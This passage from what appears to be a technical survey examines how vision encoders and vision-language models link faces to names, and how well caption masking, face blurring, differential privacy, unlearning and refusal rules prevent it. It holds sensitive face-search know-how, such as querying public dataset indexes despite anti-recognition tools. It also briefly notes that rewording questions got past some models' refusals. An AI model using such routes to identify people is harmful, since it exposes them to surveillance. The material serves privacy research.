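A vision encoder can learn to place photographs of the same person close together even when no caption contains a name. Two masked captions about Ada Brook may both contain "mayor", so training pulls both photographs towards similar text and therefore towards each other. Captions also mention beards, glasses, grey hair and age, and an encoder that has learned to recognise these traits can distinguish many faces by their combination.

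After that, one labelled photograph is enough to supply a name. The usual method is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new photograph $x$ the name that belongs to the most similar photograph in the gallery:

$$j^* = \underset{j}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \cos\big(M_{img}(x),\, M_{img}(g_j)\big)$$

Here $g_j$ is the $j$-th labelled photograph, $M_{img}$ is the image encoder and cos is cosine similarity. The system returns the name attached to $g_{j^*}$ if the similarity reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns no name.

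An invented gallery contains one photograph each of Ada Brook, Jane Holt and Clara Dunn, with embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) respectively. The threshold is 0.9.

| New photograph | Embedding | Brook | Holt | Dunn | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook on holiday | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.28 | Ada Brook |
| A stranger | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.28 | no name |

In *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, Bhat and Jain (2023) matched each of the roughly 200,000 celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset with the most similar photograph among the others. The two photographs showed the same person 80.95 percent of the time with the best CLIP model and 87.61 percent of the time with a widely used face-recognition package. Part of CLIP's score may come from pictures taken at the same event, where the clothes and background match as well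 as the face.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard et al., 2025) compares encoders trained in very different ways. The table shows how many same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild each encoder matched, at a threshold that also matched 1 percent of pairs of different people.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Same-person pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
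| DINO and DINOv2 | images without text | 15–31% |
| BLIP | web captions, partly replaced by machine-written ones | 34–46% |
| ALIGN | more than a billion images with noisy alt-text | 51% |
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | 84–92% |
| OpenCLIP | public sets of web image-text pairs | 87–97% |

DINO and DINOv2 were trained without captions, so they could not have learned any names. They still matched faces far more often than the 1 percent expected from random acceptance. This is the clearest evidence that recognition doesn't need names, although recognition without any text is fairly weak.

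An encoder trained on masked captions would probably do better than DINOv2, because it would still learn from words about people's appearance. It might do worse than CLIP if names help CLIP learn to tell similar faces apart. BLIP's low scores fit that idea, since machine-written captions contain fewer names. But ALIGN learned from raw alt-text and scored only slightly higher, so names can't be the whole explanation.

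Sony and colleagues also tested two models from InternVL3, the generation before InternVL3.5. These models matched only 37 and 48 percent of the pairs. A vision encoder that is poor at faces may be one reason the InternVL3.5 models named so few celebrities.

### How far general encoders fall behind

The gap between general encoders and dedicated face-recognition models widens when false matches have to be rare. The table shows results from *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* at a false-match rate of one in 10,000. AdaFace is a dedicated model, and BLIP-2 was the best general encoder on these tests.

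| Photographs | CLIP | BLIP-2 | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, tight crops | 63.5% | 78.9% | 99.1% |
| WebFace, 50,000 people | 30.9% | 50.2% | 99.3% |
| IJB-S, still images | 29.8% | 67.9% | 92.9% |

CLIP is also worse at matching a face to an old photograph of the same person. In Sony and colleagues' tests at the looser 1 percent threshold, one of the largest CLIP models matched 64 percent of pairs taken five years apart, but only 21 percent of those taken thirty years apart.

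George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) found even lower figures in *From Measurement to Mitigation*. They trained a simple matcher on the embeddings of 320 people and tested it on 80 others, again aiming for one false match in 10,000. It matched 16 to 20 percent of same-person pairs from CelebA with CLIP's embeddings, and less than 7 percent with those of DINOv2 and the newer DINOv3. ArcFace, a dedicated face-recognition model, reached about 94 percent. They also found that the general encoders relied more on the background than on the face, even in tightly cropped portraits.

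CLIP's 20 percent match rate is about 2,000 times better than chance, since accepting pairs at random at this threshold would match only 0.01 percent of them. George and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Persona, conclude that general encoders reveal very little about identity, which is too strong a claim for CLIP. The figures are rough, however, because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match already exceeded the target rate.

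Whether a weak matcher is dangerous depends mostly on the size of the gallery. If a stranger's photograph wrongly matches each entry with probability $f$, a gallery of $G$ people will produce

$$E = G \times f$$

false matches on average.

| Gallery | 1 false match in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 teachers at one school | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 60,000 inhabitants of a town | 600 | 6 |
| 1 billion people | 10 million | 100,000 |

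CLIP is useless for finding one face among a billion, but it could work well on a school's staff page. Masked captions often contain details that narrow the search to a group that small. If the caption of the chemistry teacher's photograph still includes "Aldermouth High School", a searcher needs photographs of only 80 people, and the school may have published them.

### Face search and web search

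Face-search services combine a dedicated matcher with a gallery of images taken from the web. Hintersdorf and colleagues recount that Clearview AI built such a service for police and other customers from billions of scraped face images, and that several countries have fined it for doing so. PimEyes opened a similar search to the public. The customer uploads a face and gets back pictures that look like the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared, which often include the person's name.

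Masking has no effect on these services because they don't use the masked model. The matching technology is very accurate under good conditions. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* quotes results from NIST, the American standards agency, in which the best algorithm missed 0.07 percent of true matches between visa photographs at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. For photographs from border kiosks, where subjects were less cooperative, the best algorithm missed 3.4 percent at a threshold that allowed one in 100,000. At one false match in 100,000, a search of a billion faces would still return about 10,000 strangers, so a service has to use a stricter threshold or rank its results and let the customer choose.

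A public training set can also be used to search for faces. LAION-5B's creators published CLIP embeddings of its images and an index for finding similar ones quickly. Bhat and Jain searched it with 1,000 celebrity photographs. For 728 of them, the index returned at least three images close enough to count as the same person. The researchers judged this only by the distance between embeddings, so some results may have been look-alikes.

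They then repeated the search after altering the photographs with Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that make small changes to a picture to defeat face recognition. The search still returned at least one match for 612 of the 728 photographs when altered with Fawkes and for 566 when altered with LowKey.

Masking the captions in a dataset like this would not stop such a search, because the index compares images and each match comes with a web address that can lead back to the original caption. A developer who publishes a masked dataset with addresses and an index is still giving people a way to look up names from faces.

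A vision-language model with web search can instead search with words. It can read a race number or a shop sign, or describe a building, then look these up and compare the results with the picture. The location and interview experiments described earlier each tested only part of the process of getting from a photograph to a name. Success will depend heavily on what else is in the picture and how much information about the person is on the web. If the model can also run a face search, it no longer needs those clues.

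### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The obvious way to measure the effect of masking is to train the same model twice, once with names in the captions and once without, and compare how well the two versions name faces. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind.

*Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) is the closest study. It compares models trained on captions with the names left in, with the names removed, and with the names replaced by more general words (hypernymization), as Google did in 2018. This is the right design for this question, but the study tested how well the models could find objects in a picture and didn't test them on faces.

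For a vision-language model, the experiment needs four versions, because names can enter through the encoder's captions or through the connecting captions:

| Encoder's captions | Connecting captions | What the version would measure |
|---|---|---|
| names kept | names kept | naming without any masking |
| names kept | masked | knowledge inherited from the encoder |
| masked | names kept | what the model learns while developers connect the parts |
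| masked | masked | guessing and the description bridge |

All four should use the same pictures, language model and training settings. Several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. The test should also count wrong names, which would provide the baseline that the 2024 study lacks. Running the nearest-neighbour test on both encoders would show whether masking makes a model worse at recognising faces or only at naming them.

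The second row is close to how developers built LLaVA, and the fourth matters most to anyone who hopes to protect people by masking. If the fully masked model did no better than guessing, developers would know that masking works as long as they apply it to every set of captions. If it did better, the most likely explanation would be the description bridge.

Comparing models trained with and without masking does not require much hardware, at least at a small scale. Hintersdorf and colleagues used only eight graphics processors to train each of their CLIP models on Conceptual Captions. A laboratory with similar equipment could take a few million unmasked image-caption pairs from a public dataset, mask the names in a copy, and train a model on each version.

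## Blurring or removing faces in the training images

Masking names leaves faces in the photographs, so some developers also blur, cover or replace the faces before training. This reduces accuracy only slightly on most tasks. But face detectors miss some faces, a mild blur leaves part of a face visible, and researchers have extracted names from models trained on pictures with blurred faces.

### From a detected face to a blurred one

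A face detector draws a box around each face, and other software then changes the pixels inside it. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, did this for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.4 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Their blurring works as follows:

1. Enlarge each box on every side by a tenth of its diagonal.
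2. Make a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside.
3. Blur both the picture $I$ and the mask, so that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The blur radius is a tenth of the largest box's diagonal.
4. Combine the original picture with the blurred one:

$$I_{new} = M_{blur} \cdot I_{blur} + (1 - M_{blur}) \cdot I$$

$M_{blur}$ is close to 1 near the middle of a box, where the blurred image shows, and falls to 0 far from any box, where the original is unchanged. In between, the two images are blended.

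A face box of 30 by 40 pixels has a diagonal of 50 pixels, so the box grows to 40 by 50 and the blur radius is 5 pixels. The blur removes fine detail, but skin tone, a dark beard or the hairline can remain visible.

Covering the box around a face with a plain colour removes everything inside it. Replacement puts an invented face there. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, cut the face out and had an image generator fill the hole. The generator never receives the original face, so this hides as much of it as covering does. If the caption still contains the person's name, the model trains on a real name paired with an invented face.

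A developer can also drop every picture that contains a face. Yang and colleagues found faces in 17 percent of ImageNet's pictures, but in 97.5 percent of those labelled "bridegroom", so a model would lose nearly all its examples of some subjects. If the detector mistakes a dog's face for a person's, blurring it does little harm, but dropping the picture loses all of it. With either method, a face that the detector misses stays in the dataset unblurred.

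### What blurring costs

Yang and colleagues trained 15 image classifiers on ImageNet with clear, blurred and covered faces, and tested each on pictures treated the same way. Hukkelås and Lindseth studied other tasks, training models on altered pictures and testing them on the originals. Scores in the table are out of 100 and are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Clear | Blurred | Covered | Replaced |
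|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.1 | not tested |
| Outlining objects in street scenes | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| Locating joints and facial points | 65.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 |

ImageNet accuracy fell most for objects close to faces. For harmonicas, the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 8.9 percentage points. The street-scene scores barely changed, partly because the detector found faces for only 4,456 of 17,919 people, so the training pictures were almost unaltered. Scores fell most on the third task because it includes finding eyes, ears and noses.

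Hiding faces in the training images seems to harm the performance of CLIP models only slightly. In *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, blurring lowered ImageNet accuracy from 20.9 to 19.6 percent when models were trained on one filtered subset and from 28.7 to 28.2 percent with another. *Privacy Blur* (2025) found that several ways of hiding faces all had a negligible effect in a larger test on 2.1 billion image-text pairs. One of them filled each face box with its average colour, which leaves no facial features. A developer training a CLIP model therefore has little reason to choose a mild blur. CommonPool's curators warn that blurring may do more harm to models that have to generate faces.

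Blurring the faces in one dataset doesn't stop a model from learning about faces later. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on 5,000 clear portraits to recognise features such as smiles and glasses. The classifiers first trained on blurred faces did about as well overall as those first trained on clear ones.

### The faces that detectors miss

CommonPool's curators used SCRFD, a free face detector. They compared it with Amazon's paid service, Rekognition, on 3,293 pictures, and counted a picture as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it.

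| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 90.53% | 75.87% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 93.75% | 86.09% |

Yang and colleagues put the cost of running Rekognition on ImageNet at up to $1,500. At the same price per picture, running it on CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures would cost about $13 million. Yang and colleagues also paid people to correct the boxes, which reduced the missed faces in 20 difficult categories from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 pictures. CommonPool has too many pictures for people to correct the boxes by hand.

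CommonPool's download script blurs the boxed faces by default, but users can switch this off, and the original images remain on the web at the addresses listed in the dataset. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use the boxes the curators published to cut out faces and build a collection. The boxes mostly save computing time, since free detectors can find the faces without them.

In their audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues estimated how many pictures with faces SCRFD had missed:

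1. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures and compared the results with SCRFD's boxes.
2. In 1,445 pictures, Rekognition reported a face and SCRFD had found none.
3. They looked at these pictures and found human faces in 854. Another 357 showed drawings, and 234 were false detections.
4. They scaled the 854 up to the full dataset:

$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8 \text{ billion} \approx 109 \text{ million}$$

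Allowing for sampling error, they put the number between 100 and 119 million. The true figure is probably higher, because this method excludes faces that both detectors missed and pictures in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. The curators' own test implies a larger number, roughly 190 million. Their figures fit a sample in which about 16 percent of pictures had clearly visible faces. If SCRFD fails on 9.5 percent of those, it leaves a clear face in 1.5 percent of all pictures.

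Most of the missed faces in the audit were small, with boxes of less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square. Few people could recognise a stranger from a face that small. But the auditors also found many sharp faces. Of the 854 pictures, 48 clearly showed a child under 13, and 52 had a name in the picture or its caption. At that rate, the full dataset would contain nearly 7 million pictures with both a name and an unblurred face.

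SCRFD also missed faces in some of the most sensitive image-text pairs. It drew no box on 20 of the 139 pictures that showed faces and had text linking a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation.

### Extracting names from models trained on blurred faces

Webster and Furon tested whether blurring faces had stopped CLIP models from learning who people were. They used their extraction method, which gives a name only when one candidate clearly beats the others. Two of the models had trained on DataComp data with blurred faces, and one on LAION-2B with unblurred faces. The table shows the share of people named at 95 percent precision.

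| Model | Faces in training | Ordinary photographs | Tight face crops | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | clear | 44.78% | 25.91% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14 | blurred | 36.25% | 2.11% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16 | blurred | 6.14% | 6.14% | 0.51% |

The 36.25 percent figure matters most to a dataset developer because it comes from a model trained on blurred faces and tested on clear ones. Someone using such a model to identify a stranger would also give it a clear face.

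The "ordinary" photographs show a head with a small margin, so they contain hair, ears and perhaps a collar, but little clothing or background. When tight crops removed that margin, ViT-L-14 lost 94 percent of its successes, while the model trained on clear faces lost 42 percent. ViT-L-14 seems to have relied much more than the other model on what surrounds the face, as one would expect if its training pictures hid most facial detail.

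ViT-L-14 apparently needed some information from the face as well as the hair, because it named almost nobody when only the face was blurred, even though much of the hair stayed visible. Webster and Furon conclude that the blur used in training was probably too weak.

The model could also have learned to identify people from the faces that SCRFD missed. If SCRFD misses 9.5 percent of faces, about 95 of a celebrity's 1,000 captioned photographs stay unblurred. In the LAION-400M tests described earlier, 25 to 50 named pairs were enough for CLIP to learn to identify most of the people tested. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the result comes from missed faces and how much from weak blurring.

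The exact percentages are uncertain. Webster and Furon report 24.92 percent for ViT-L-14 in their main results instead of 36.25, and don't explain the difference. ViT-B-16's identical scores on two kinds of photograph are also odd. The results show that blurring did not prevent extraction, but they don't show how much protection it gave, because Webster and Furon didn't test a version of either DataComp model trained on the same pictures with clear faces.

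### Why pixelating faces made little difference in another study

In the leakage study described earlier, Caldarella and colleagues pixelated the celebrities' faces with a 10-by-10 grid and asked five vision-language models who the celebrity was. They also tried pixelating the face and changing the background together. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each model named the celebrity correctly.

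| Model | Original | Face pixelated | Pixelated, on white | Pixelated, on a landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.56 | 8.77 | 7.83 | 7.55 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6.83 | 4.93 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| PaliGemma | 7.66 | 5.89 | 5.35 | 5.01 |
| BLIP-2 (FLAN-T5) | 7.21 | 6.36 | 5.25 | 4.39 |
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 4.60 | 6.36 | 4.36 | 3.66 |

Caldarella and colleagues conclude that blurring has little effect. This fits LLaVA-1.5 better than LLaVA-1.6, which lost more than a quarter of its correct answers with pixelation alone and more than half when the background was also changed. The rise for one BLIP-2 model may come from the wording of the question, because that model's results varied a lot with wording, and the "original" column averages six wordings while the others use one.

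Even so, these drops are much smaller than those in Webster and Furon's test, where heavy blurring stopped nearly all extraction. Training on clear faces doesn't explain the difference, because ViT-G-14 had also trained on clear faces and its result fell from 44.78 to 0.03 percent. The kind of vision encoder probably doesn't explain it either, since LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder. Three other differences matter more.

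A 10-by-10 grid keeps 100 patches of colour, enough to show skin tone, a beard or dark glasses. Webster and Furon's blur presumably left less detail, but they describe its strength only as heavy.

**Cues outside the face.** Caldarella and colleagues used whole photographs, and even their cut-outs kept the person's body, hair and clothes. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) reports that image-search models could find the same person again from upper clothing or accessories alone. This works best when the person wears the same clothes in both pictures.

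Webster and Furon's method pools many photographs of a person and discards uncertain names, while Caldarella and colleagues counted every right answer from a single photograph, including lucky guesses. If guesses made up 4 percentage points of each LLaVA-1.6 score, as in the earlier example, pixelation would have cut real recognition from 2.8 to 0.9 percent, a fall of about two thirds.

The two results are therefore compatible. Heavy blurring can stop a model from confidently naming someone from a picture of their head, while mild pixelation of a full photograph leaves plenty of information to guess from. To test this, researchers could apply several strengths of blur to the same photographs, give them to both kinds of model, and count both right and wrong names.

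Covering the whole body would remove clothing cues from training data, but it can also leave a model barely able to outline people. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's street scenes, it reduced a model's score on this task from 35.0 to 0.7. Replacing people with generated bodies reduced the score to 20.3.

In both naming studies, the researchers blurred their test photographs. The results are useful to someone who wants to blur a picture before posting it, or to a company that blurs pictures its users upload, but they don't measure what a model learns from blurred training data. To measure that, researchers would have to train two models on the same image-text pairs, one with clear faces and one with blurred faces, and test both on clear photographs. CommonPool's curators trained models this way to measure accuracy, so a naming test would need little extra work.

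### Combining blurring with name masking

A developer who masks names and hides faces leaves a pair with both a name and a visible face only when both detectors fail. If they fail independently, with recall $r_n$ for names and $r_f$ for faces, the chance that someone with $n$ pairs keeps at least one is

$$P = 1 - \big(1 - (1 - r_n)(1 - r_f)\big)^n$$

If masking catches 95 percent of names and SCRFD detects 90.53 percent of faces, the chance that at least one of 75 pairs keeps both the name and the face is about 30 percent, compared with 98 percent for name masking alone. The real benefit may be smaller, because both methods can fail repeatedly on copies of the same press photograph. The estimate also assumes that a detected face becomes unrecognisable, which CommonPool's blurring apparently did not achieve. Filling the box around the face with one colour would come closer, though the surrounding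 hair and clothes would remain.

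## Limiting what the model learns or says: private training, unlearning and refusals

Masking and blurring change the training data. Developers can also change the training procedure so that each image-text pair has less influence (private training), edit the finished model to remove what it learned about a particular person (unlearning), or make the model refuse when a user asks who is in a photograph. Refusals leave the link between a face and a name in the model, while private training and unlearning can weaken it but usually make the model less accurate.

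### Hiding random words during training

Random caption masking hides some of the words in each caption and picks different words each time training passes through the dataset. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, used it to stop CLIP from memorising details of its training pictures. They measured memorisation as follows:

1. They trained two CLIP models on separate sets of 10 million pairs.
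2. They took a caption from the first model's training set and had both models find the closest matches in a public collection of pictures.
3. They counted how many objects from the original picture appeared in each model's matches.

If the first model's matches contain more of these objects, it has probably memorised something about the picture that the caption doesn't mention. The researchers took the share of captions for which the first model did better and subtracted the share for which it did worse. Without memorisation, the difference would be about zero.

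Ordinary training gave a difference of 9.2 percentage points. Hiding 30 percent of the words reduced it to 3.8 points, and hiding half reduced it to 1.9. At 30 percent, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2 to 24.1 percent.

Unlike name masking, which hides a name every time, random masking hides it only some of the time. If "Ada Brook" is two tokens and the software hides 30 percent of tokens, the full name survives with probability $0.7^2$, or 49 percent. These models went through their data 200 times, so the full name would appear with the same picture about 98 times. Even with half the tokens hidden, it would appear about 50 times. In the controlled experiment described earlier, 50 passes over a single named pair were enough for CLIP to learn a quarter of the people. Jayaraman and colleagues measured objects, not names or faces, so their result doesn't show that random masking protects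 anyone's identity.

Varying the captions can reduce memorisation without lowering accuracy. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP with five different captions per picture instead of one. Memorisation, by their measure, fell slightly from 0.438 to 0.423, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.1 to 64.9 percent. Captions written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as human ones. To protect privacy, the new captions would have to leave out the name, since five versions that all contain "Ada Brook" would still teach the model her name.

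### A guarantee for each picture

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure $M$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $O$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. If both were zero, adding or removing the record would make no difference to the model.

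The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. Calculate separately how each record in the batch would change the model.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Add the changes together, then add random noise.
4. Update the model with the noisy total.

In image-text training, a record is normally one pair. A person who appears in $k$ pairs therefore gets a weaker guarantee than the stated $\varepsilon$ suggests. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and someone removes Ada Brook's pairs from the dataset one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $D_{-k}$ is the dataset without any of her pairs, then

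$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_{-k}) \in O]$$

So a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for each picture becomes $k\varepsilon$ for the person.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Brook's pictures were in the training data. Studying the model can raise that estimate to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}/(1+e^{k\varepsilon})$.

| $\varepsilon$ per pair | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 75 pairs |
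|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, note that models with an $\varepsilon$ as high as 100 have resisted attacks in experiments. But at that level the mathematical guarantee is almost empty, so the evidence of protection comes from the experiments.

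The obvious remedy is to treat all of a person's pictures as one record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards agency NIST, covers this choice. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, Captain Compliance's summary of the guidelines, protecting all of a person's data is the safest default. With a scraped image dataset, however, the developer would first have to find out which pictures show the same person, probably by running face recognition on everyone in the dataset, which is itself a serious intrusion.

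### What private training costs

CLIP is difficult to train with DP-SGD because its objective compares every image-caption pair with the others in the batch, so the software can't calculate each pair's effect separately for the first step. Sander and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to write captions, a task it can learn from one pair at a time. They used 233 million pairs from LAION-2B, after removing near-duplicates and blurring faces.

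The table shows how well the model recognised ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, either with no further training or with ten labelled examples of each. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

| Privacy setting | No further training | Ten examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 57.9% |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| $\varepsilon = 2$ | 3.2% | 23.9% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.1% | 19.9% |

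Accuracy fell much less on tests of whether the model could tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse." On one such test, the model scored 86.6 percent with private training at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 87.0 percent without it.

Private training also needs a lot of data. With 23 million pairs, nearly twice as many as in Conceptual 12M, the model recognised only 0.7 percent of the objects at $\varepsilon = 8$ without further training. With 2.3 million pairs, it did no better than chance. The largest model in the study took about 13 days to train on 128 graphics processors, even after the team made training nearly five times faster.

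The guarantee at $\varepsilon = 8$ is also very weak for anyone with several pictures. When $\delta$ isn't zero, the argument above also increases the allowance, to

$$\delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$$

Sander and colleagues set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of training pairs. With 233 million pairs, the allowance exceeds 1 for anyone who appears in four or more pairs, so the formula sets no limit for them. More careful accounting might give a somewhat better result.

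A developer can lose less accuracy by taking an existing model that was trained without privacy and fine-tuning it privately. In *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP this way, limiting how much each batch, rather than each pair, could change the model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the model classified 95.2 percent of them correctly at $\varepsilon = 3$, compared with 95.1 percent without privacy. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and any names CLIP learned in its original training are still in the model.

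*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) offers an even narrower guarantee, which covers the example pictures that someone gives a trained model to show it a task. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the method scored 50 percent on questions about photographs, compared with 55 percent without privacy protection and 35 percent without examples.

These studies measured how useful private models are but did not test whether the models could name people. In principle, differential privacy gives the strongest protection to someone with only one or two pictures. If a name detector occasionally misses such a person's name, only one or two named captions remain, so name masking and differential privacy could work well together for private individuals. Differential privacy would do little for a celebrity with thousands of captions.

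### Making CLIP forget a name or a face

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds particular information. The thorough way is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* describes a shortcut for CLIP that takes a few minutes and doesn't need the original training data.

A backdoor is normally something an attacker plants in a model, so that a hidden trigger produces a response the attacker has chosen. Here the trigger is a person's name, and the response is the embedding of a neutral word:

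1. Copy the text encoder and keep the original unchanged for reference.
2. Put "Ada Brook" into many ordinary captions in place of a random word.
3. Train the copy to give each of these captions the embedding that the original encoder gives when "human" replaces the name.
4. At the same time, train the copy to agree with the original on captions without the name.

The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \cos\big(M(x), \tilde{M}(x)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}\sum_{x \in Z} \cos\big(\Delta, \tilde{M}(x)\big) + \beta\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta \rVert$$

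$M$ is the original encoder, $\tilde{M}$ is the copy, and $\Delta$ is the neutral embedding. $T$ contains ordinary captions, and $Z$ contains captions with the name. The first term keeps the copy useful, the second removes the person, and the third discourages large changes to the model's parameters, $\theta$. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts.

For the image encoder, the trigger is the person's face. The researchers pasted faces into ordinary pictures and trained the copy to output the average embedding of many people's faces. About 30 photographs of each person were enough.

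They then ran the identity inference attack on celebrities whom it had previously detected every time.

| Encoder changed | People the attack still detected | Accuracy lost with 64 people removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | none, with up to 64 names removed | 0.05 to 0.68 points |
| Image | none with one or two people removed, more as the number grew | 4.7 to 5.9 points |
| Both | none | about as much as for the image encoder |

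Faces were harder to remove than names, perhaps because a name is always spelled the same way, while a face changes with angle, light and age.

Removing a name from CLIP's text encoder leaves other ways to identify the person. The researchers expect that "Terminator" might still match Arnold Schwarzenegger's face after his name is removed. The change also doesn't affect a model like LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder, and it doesn't stop someone from matching faces against a labelled gallery.

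The edited encoder could reveal who asked to be forgotten. All the removed names have almost the same embedding as "human", so anyone with a copy of the encoder could run a list of names through it and look for that embedding. The method also needs the names or photographs of everyone it protects, and 64 people is far fewer than the millions in a web dataset.

### Forgetting facts without forgetting the person

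Vision-language models are harder to edit because they can identify a person from names, faces, documents and relationships. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, built IDUnlearn-Bench to test unlearning across these kinds of information. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a written profile, and fine-tuned six open models on questions about them. They then applied seven unlearning methods to make the models forget one or five of the people, and tested the models on nine tasks in four groups.

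The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the task was to forget five people. MMUnlearner changes only the parameters most closely linked to the target, here those in the language part of the model. R2MU alters the model's internal representations. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Before learning | After learning | MMUnlearner | R2MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fact about a forgotten person | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
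| Name the person from a fact, record or picture | 13.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Confirm that two items belong to the same person | 0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Combine clues about the person and their relationships | 28.9 | 71.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Give a fact about someone else | 7.7 | 100 | 64.0 | 8.2 |

R2MU removed the five people by erasing nearly everything the model had learned about all 60. MMUnlearner was more selective, but the model still lost over a third of the facts about the other 55. After MMUnlearner, the model was also slightly more likely to confirm that two items belonged to the same forgotten person, with correct answers rising from 26 to 31 on a test of only 40 questions. The right answer was always "yes", so the higher score could reflect either knowledge or a tendency to agree.

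A smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the model kept 93.7 percent of the facts about other people after the same unlearning. However, it could still combine clues about the people it was meant to forget 75.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than before.

After unlearning, a model may still name a person from a fact even when it rarely gives that fact from the name. Sun, Li and colleagues tested facts that the model had known in both directions, so that it could give, for example, a person's address from their name and the name from the address. After MMUnlearner, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the right fact for a name only 4 percent of the time, but the right name for a fact 60 percent of the time. A developer who only asks the model about Ada Brook by name could miss that it still names her when someone describes her.

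Removing five people from a model was also usually harder than removing one, with more information surviving in 16 of 20 comparisons. A real company might get thousands of deletion requests, and its model would have learned about those people from scattered web pages instead of a tidy set of questions and answers.

### Telling the model not to answer

Developers can make a model refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, putting a rule in the instructions it receives before each conversation, or running separate software that blocks certain requests and answers. In the tests described earlier, rewording the question got past some models' refusals.

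The large companies introduced such rules early. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI reported that it could make the model refuse to identify people more than 98 percent of the time in internal tests. Anthropic's published 2024 instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model to respond as if it were completely face blind. If a user named the person in a photograph, Claude could discuss that person but not confirm that the photograph showed them.

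Later models differ widely in how they respond. In the face tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 answered "no" to the right name for nearly every famous face, while Kimi-K3 usually answered "yes". *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) obscured Leonardo DiCaprio in a picture and asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in it. The model named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson, and its guesses changed when the question was repeated. A model that doesn't refuse can therefore give someone the wrong name.

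Refusal rates also depend on what a test counts as a refusal. For *MultiPriv*, Sun and colleagues had a language model judge the answers and count as refusals only those that clearly declined, for example by citing privacy. A plain "no, that isn't her" would count as an attempt. By this standard, GPT-5.6's answers to the famous faces would look like mistakes, even if they came from a rule against naming people.

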